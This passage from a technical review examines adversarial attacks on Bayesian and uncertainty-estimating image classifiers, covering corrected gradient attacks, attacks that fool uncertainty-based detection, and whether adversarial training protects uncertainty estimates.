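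The code averaged the gradients of the separate losses, but it should have used the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. Rawat and colleagues had found that their uncertainty measures behaved similarly with either method, so this fault may have mattered least.

With the corrected attack, accuracy collapsed:

| Network | Reported at ε = 0.1: FGSM | Reported at ε = 0.1: PGD | Corrected at ε = 0.3: FGSM | Corrected at ε = 0.3: PGD |
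|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 97.0% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 93.8% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrected attack was also three times as strong, and Hummel and colleagues' ordinary network also lost nearly all its accuracy between those two strengths. The table shows that the Bayesian networks fail at ε = 0.3, but not how much of the original result at ε = 0.1 was due to the faults. Feng and colleagues tested their own networks at smaller strengths. Accuracy varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and the Bayesian networks had no clear advantage. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theory about the limit.

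Similar errors affected other work. One team trained a Bayesian network with an extra penalty meant to make it more robust, but computed the attack's gradient from a single random draw. When Feng and colleagues corrected this and other faults, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.16 fell from 44.2% to 24.0%. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, the random-set network's gradient vanished without any such error.

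Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the size of the gradient during an attack and raising ε to see whether the model eventually fails. If it doesn't, the researcher should suspect the attack and try one computed on a single fixed network. Apparent robustness at ε = 0.5 is especially suspect on MNIST, because changes of that size can erase a digit.

### A correction to the cats-and-dogs test

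Feng and colleagues also found faults in Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs, which had favoured mutual information over entropy. The code scaled the network's internal signals using statistics from each group of images, so it could have separated attacked photographs from clean ones using information a real detector would not have. It also clipped the noisy photographs to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels ran up to 255. The clipping removed most of their content and left them looking alike, so their mutual information was very low. Since these photographs counted as clean, the attacked ones seemed unusually uncertain by comparison.

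After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain photographs did not improve accuracy on the rest, and mutual information was no better than entropy. Smith and Gal's AUROC of 0.728 for mutual information is therefore unreliable. Schweighofer and colleagues' finding that disagreement works best against PGD does not depend on that figure.

### Four inference methods under the same attacks

To compare inference methods, Feng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST once in the ordinary way and four times with Bayesian methods: HMC, MC dropout, variational inference over the weights, and a newer variational method that works with the functions the network can compute. All five networks classified about 99% of clean digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, none of the Bayesian networks was more accurate than the ordinary one under 40-step PGD, and only the function-based network was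 more accurate under FGSM.

| Method | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Selective accuracy, FGSM | Selective accuracy, PGD | Selective accuracy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MC dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Variational, weights | 2.6% | 0.6% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Variational, functions | 41.9% | 0.6% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
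| Ordinary | 37.2% | 1.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

For the last three columns, the test set was half clean and half attacked. Feng and colleagues rejected from 0% to 99% of the images, starting with those with the highest predictive entropy, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across these rejection rates. PGD+ adds 40 steps that lower the uncertainty.

If every attack succeeds, rejecting images at random scores 50%, a perfect detector scores 84.7%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 15.3%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for the last two, but those figures treat the accuracy curves as straight lines.) Under FGSM the benchmarks are higher, because the networks still classify some attacked digits correctly. MC dropout scored 83.3%, a good result given that random rejection would score about 55% and perfect rejection about 88%.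 HMC scored 86.7%, where random rejection would score 60% and perfect rejection 91%. Both methods achieved about 86% of the possible improvement over random rejection, so HMC detected FGSM no better than dropout did.

Under PGD, selective accuracy fell well below 50% for the three approximate methods, so the networks were more certain about attacked digits than about clean ones, even though PGD doesn't target uncertainty. HMC stayed above 50%, even under PGD+. Feng and colleagues' statement that these attacks "essentially completely fool" detection is therefore too strong for HMC on MNIST. It fits better on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where HMC scored 47.7% under PGD and 41.3% under PGD+, and the approximate methods scored 32% or less.

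More exact inference thus improved the warning under PGD but left accuracy near zero. It is unclear, though, how exact the inference was. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 digits. They discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100, and each draw followed a path of 20 steps of size 0.001. Such short paths may have explored only a small part of the posterior. The paper also gives two figures for this network's clean accuracy, 99.3% in its results and about 96% in its description of the training. Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave with HMC.

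They suggest combining Bayesian inference with adversarial training, but training on attacked images changes the data, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead describes the attacker as a random process, such as one gradient step followed by Gaussian noise, and uses that process to train variational networks on MNIST. Its tests include PGD+. Any protection gained this way would come from anticipating the attack rather than from sampling the weights more exactly.

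## Can the uncertainty estimate itself be fooled?

FGSM is designed to raise the classifier's loss, so any change in entropy is a side effect. Rawat and colleagues found that uncertainty rises under FGSM and concluded that it could be used to build effective detectors. But this conclusion holds only if attackers ignore the detector. An attacker who knows that a post office sends uncertain digits to a person has a reason to fool the uncertainty estimate as well.

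Attacks aimed only at changing the predicted label don't always raise entropy either. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three strong attacks with a tiny perturbation (ε = 0.004) to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Accuracy and entropy both fell on most of the 16 datasets.

### Attacking the label and attacking the uncertainty

An attacker may want to lower the uncertainty estimate so that a wrong answer gets through without a check. An attacker may also want to raise it on digits that the classifier reads correctly, so that the post office's staff have to check many letters that don't need their attention.

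An attack can raise or lower the classifier's uncertainty with a smaller change to the image than it needs to change the label. Consider two images in the two-class linear model, again with ‖w‖₁ = 40. The model classifies one correctly with a margin of 3 and misclassifies the other with a margin of −2. The attack lowers both margins.

| ε | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer |
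|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| 0.0125 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 0.025 | 0.881 | 0.953 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepts only the correctly classified image at ε = 0 and only the misclassified one at ε = 0.025, even though neither predicted label has changed. Changing the predicted label of the correctly classified image would take an ε of more than 0.075.

In this model, FGSM with the true label has this effect while ε is small. Once the predicted label changes, an attacker who wants the wrong answer to look certain can keep going in the same direction, but one who wants it to look uncertain has to stay near the decision boundary.

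*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* illustrates the conflict between changing labels and raising entropy. It tested a variational MNIST network that was 96% accurate on clean digits, limiting the overall length of each perturbation to 2. An attack on the label reduced accuracy to 6%, while one that raised entropy reduced it only to 89%. An attack that split its steps between the two aims reduced it to 53%.

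### Wrong answers that look certain

FGSM made Bradshaw and colleagues' Gaussian process hybrid uncertain by moving digits away from the training examples. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attack could fool a Gaussian process classifier without raising its uncertainty. They trained small two-class models, including one for 1s and 9s and one for 3s and 8s, and optimized them on only 750 samples. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 and no more uncertainty than the original.

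The attack produced a confident wrong answer for every image, though the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra perturbation. For 1s and 9s, the average change per pixel was 0.053 with or without that requirement. For 3s and 8s, it was 0.030 with the requirement and 0.029 without it.

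The researchers then showed the same images to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to make them. The network was confident about many of the images it misclassified and unsure about some that it classified correctly. They also tested it on images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack using an ordinary network. On those, the Bayesian network was generally less confident when it was wrong, so whether its uncertainty reveals an error can depend on the attack.

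Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense". However, their models were small and had only two classes, and they don't report what share of the images fooled the Bayesian network with high confidence. Their experiment therefore can't show how often a detector would fail. Dropout-based detection has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner defeated Feinman and colleagues' dropout-based detector in 2017.

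### Making digits look unfamiliar and letters familiar

Uncertainty is also supposed to identify inputs that have no right answer, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked this use. They trained a variational Bayesian network on MNIST and also gave it images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset. Without an attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the letters had higher entropy. They designed the attack to raise the entropy of the digits and lower that of the letters.

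Changes with a total length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, spreading that length evenly over 784 pixels changes each by 0.5/√784, or about 0.018. FGSM at its usual ε of 0.25 moves each pixel 14 times as far before clipping. The attack could instead put the whole change into one pixel, but that pixel would move only halfway from background to ink. The change is also much shorter than those Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a wrong digit on another network.

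Arce and colleagues also measured selective accuracy on an equal mix of digits and letters, where every answer for a letter is wrong. Accuracy was high without an attack but fell sharply under attack, whatever share of the images they kept.

A second version of the attack tried to make all ten probabilities equal for digits and to put all the probability on one class for letters. It raised the entropy of digits more effectively than the first version did and lowered the entropy of letters about as well. Arce and colleagues adapted the first version to a deep ensemble with few changes, by treating the members as draws from a Bayesian network. They plot the ensemble's entropy under attack, but their written conclusions cover only the variational networks.

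Their network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so a larger one might resist better. They also found entropy easier to raise than to lower, but they raised it on digits and lowered it on letters, so the difference could come from the images as much as from the direction of the change. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found the opposite for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Attacks on those networks could push confidence almost to 1 but had trouble lowering it.

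### Confidence that ranks wrong answers above right ones

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) designed an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones, without changing any of the answers. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see nothing unusual. Kopetzki and colleagues had considered a similar attack on Dirichlet networks.

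The tests used ImageNet photographs. The main measure was the error rate on the accepted images, averaged over all rejection rates. On this measure, rejecting images at random gives a score equal to the model's overall error rate. The table gives results for white-box attacks.

| Model and measure | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50, confidence | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% |
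| Ensemble of 5, confidence | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 22.4% |
| Ensemble of 10, confidence | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, entropy | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.6% | 28.4% |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, variance | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% | 28.4% |

At ε = 0.005, every model in the table did far worse than random rejection. The attack almost completely reversed the single ResNet-50's ranking of right and wrong answers. The model's average would have been 58.2% if every wrong answer had ranked above every right one. For EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

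Larger ensembles withstood the smallest perturbations better than smaller ones, but had little advantage at ε = 0.005. Variance across dropout passes, which measures disagreement, was about as vulnerable as entropy. At ε = 0.005, attacking the model's ordinary confidence with dropout off degraded both measures more than attacking them directly. Keeping the choice of measure secret may therefore give a defender little protection.

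Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary image file. With 256 levels per colour, one level is 0.0039. The average change in the ResNet-50 test at ε = 0.005 was only 0.0022, because larger steps would often have changed the answer, so rounding would remove many of the changes. However, Galil and El-Yaniv also ran attacks without access to the target model, using other networks to compute the changes. With a limit of 0.05, the average change to EfficientNetB0's images was 0.029, or about seven levels. The average error rate rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, which is worse than the 22.3% for random rejection.

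They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to reject, after training it on CIFAR-10. In one version, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.7% to about 8%. Its error rate on all images was 6.5%, so under attack it was wrong more often on the images it accepted than on the full set.

The attacker needs to know which of the model's answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv consider this a weakness for large-scale attacks, though another accurate model could supply most of the labels. Someone addressing letters to a post office would already know the correct digits, having written them.

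This attack was not tested on MNIST, where it would have fewer mistakes to exploit because it leaves every answer unchanged. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate and the attack completely reverses its confidence ranking, so that the most confident 1% of its answers are all wrong. The error rate, averaged over every share of answers that could be accepted, is then 5.6%. The attacker could do more harm by sending correctly read digits to the staff, or by changing labels as well.

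### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty too?

In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) propose that training a network to keep its label under attack also makes its entropy harder to manipulate, so defenders may not need a separate defence for uncertainty. They measure this with the uncertainty span, the highest entropy an attacker can produce for an image minus the lowest. A small span limits how far any attack can raise or lower the entropy.

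Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of class A for an image. Ordinary training leads the network to output z. Now suppose an attacker can move the output by β in either direction. Adversarial training then minimizes

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

where α is the network's output on the clean image. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

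When β is below 0.5, this moves the output towards 0.5. For example, if z is 0.95 and β is 0.1, the network outputs 0.86, which has an entropy of 0.40 nats instead of 0.20. Adversarial training thus makes the network less confident on clean images.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes it harder for an attack to raise entropy to its maximum, because the attack must reach the boundary between the classes. They also conclude that lowering entropy to a given level takes a larger reduction, because the adversarially trained network starts with higher entropy. Both conclusions are plausible, but the proof covers only the entropy of clean images. It doesn't show that adversarial training narrows the range of entropy an attacker can reach, and an attacker can raise entropy considerably without reaching the boundary.

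The tests covered 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection, with 8,000 images per network. Fifteen of the networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs and eight classified ImageNet photographs.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation strength (ε) | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Smallest average span | 0.34 nats | 1.35 nats |
| Largest average span | 0.92 nats | 2.27 nats |
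| Highest possible entropy | 2.30 nats | 6.91 nats |

The table leaves out one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.15, because Ledda and colleagues suspect that the attack on it relied on misleading gradients. As the theory predicts, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident on clean images. Even after an attack that lowered entropy, only five were overconfident on average.

Resistance to label attacks only roughly predicted the span. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest span kept 63.9% accuracy under label attacks, while the one with the smallest reliable span kept 52.5%. The comparison also includes no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show how much adversarial training reduced the span.

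A test on image segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel, did include an ordinary network. Its average span was 2.64 nats out of a possible 3.04, compared with 0.25 for an adversarially trained network. The two networks also had different designs, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

Ledda and colleagues then lowered the entropy of predictions on unfamiliar images to hide them among CIFAR-10 photographs. For photographs of new classes, the AUROC of five networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. A sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so it was usually more certain about an unfamiliar photograph than a familiar one. The researchers say the attacks did not completely break detection, which is true of five networks but hard to defend for the sixth.

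Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant benefit from adversarial training, although their results suggest it helped somewhat at the smaller of two perturbation sizes. At ε = 0.0005, their attack raised the average error rate to 14.5% for an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 and 29.2% for the ordinary version. At ε = 0.005, the rates were about equal, at 57.0% and 55.3%. The training method they tested was meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, so it may have protected less well than the methods in RobustBench.

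The two teams also measured different things. A network can have a small span and still rank its answers badly under attack. For example, if a right answer has an entropy of 0.30 nats and a wrong one has 0.40, raising the first by 0.06 and lowering the second by the same amount reverses their order. Adversarially trained networks keep some useful ranking against attacks on the label alone. Sournac and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network gave a random error more uncertainty than a random correct answer 87% of the time on clean images and 78% under PGD.

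Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and that stronger attacks might change their results. They also studied only the entropy of single networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training protects the disagreement among a Bayesian network's draws.

The MNIST tests in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* give some evidence for variational networks. Changes were again limited to a length of 2. The table's loss is the average of −ln p for the correct digit.

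| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, label attack | Accuracy, entropy-raising attack | Loss, clean | Loss, entropy-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial, one-step | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial, one-step with random noise | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mixed attacks, including one on entropy | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

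One-step adversarial training without noise failed here. An even guess among ten digits has a loss of 2.30, so a loss of 2.82 from a network that reads 87% of clean digits correctly suggests that its mistakes were extremely confident. Ledda and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite. Adding noise to the training attacks made the network much more accurate, and it lost only three percentage points when the attack raised entropy, compared with seven for the ordinary network.

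On MNIST, adversarial training protected the labels far more clearly than the probabilities. No adversarially trained network had a lower loss than the ordinary one under the entropy-raising attack. The network trained on mixed attacks, which included one on entropy, came close, with a loss of 0.43 compared with 0.41.
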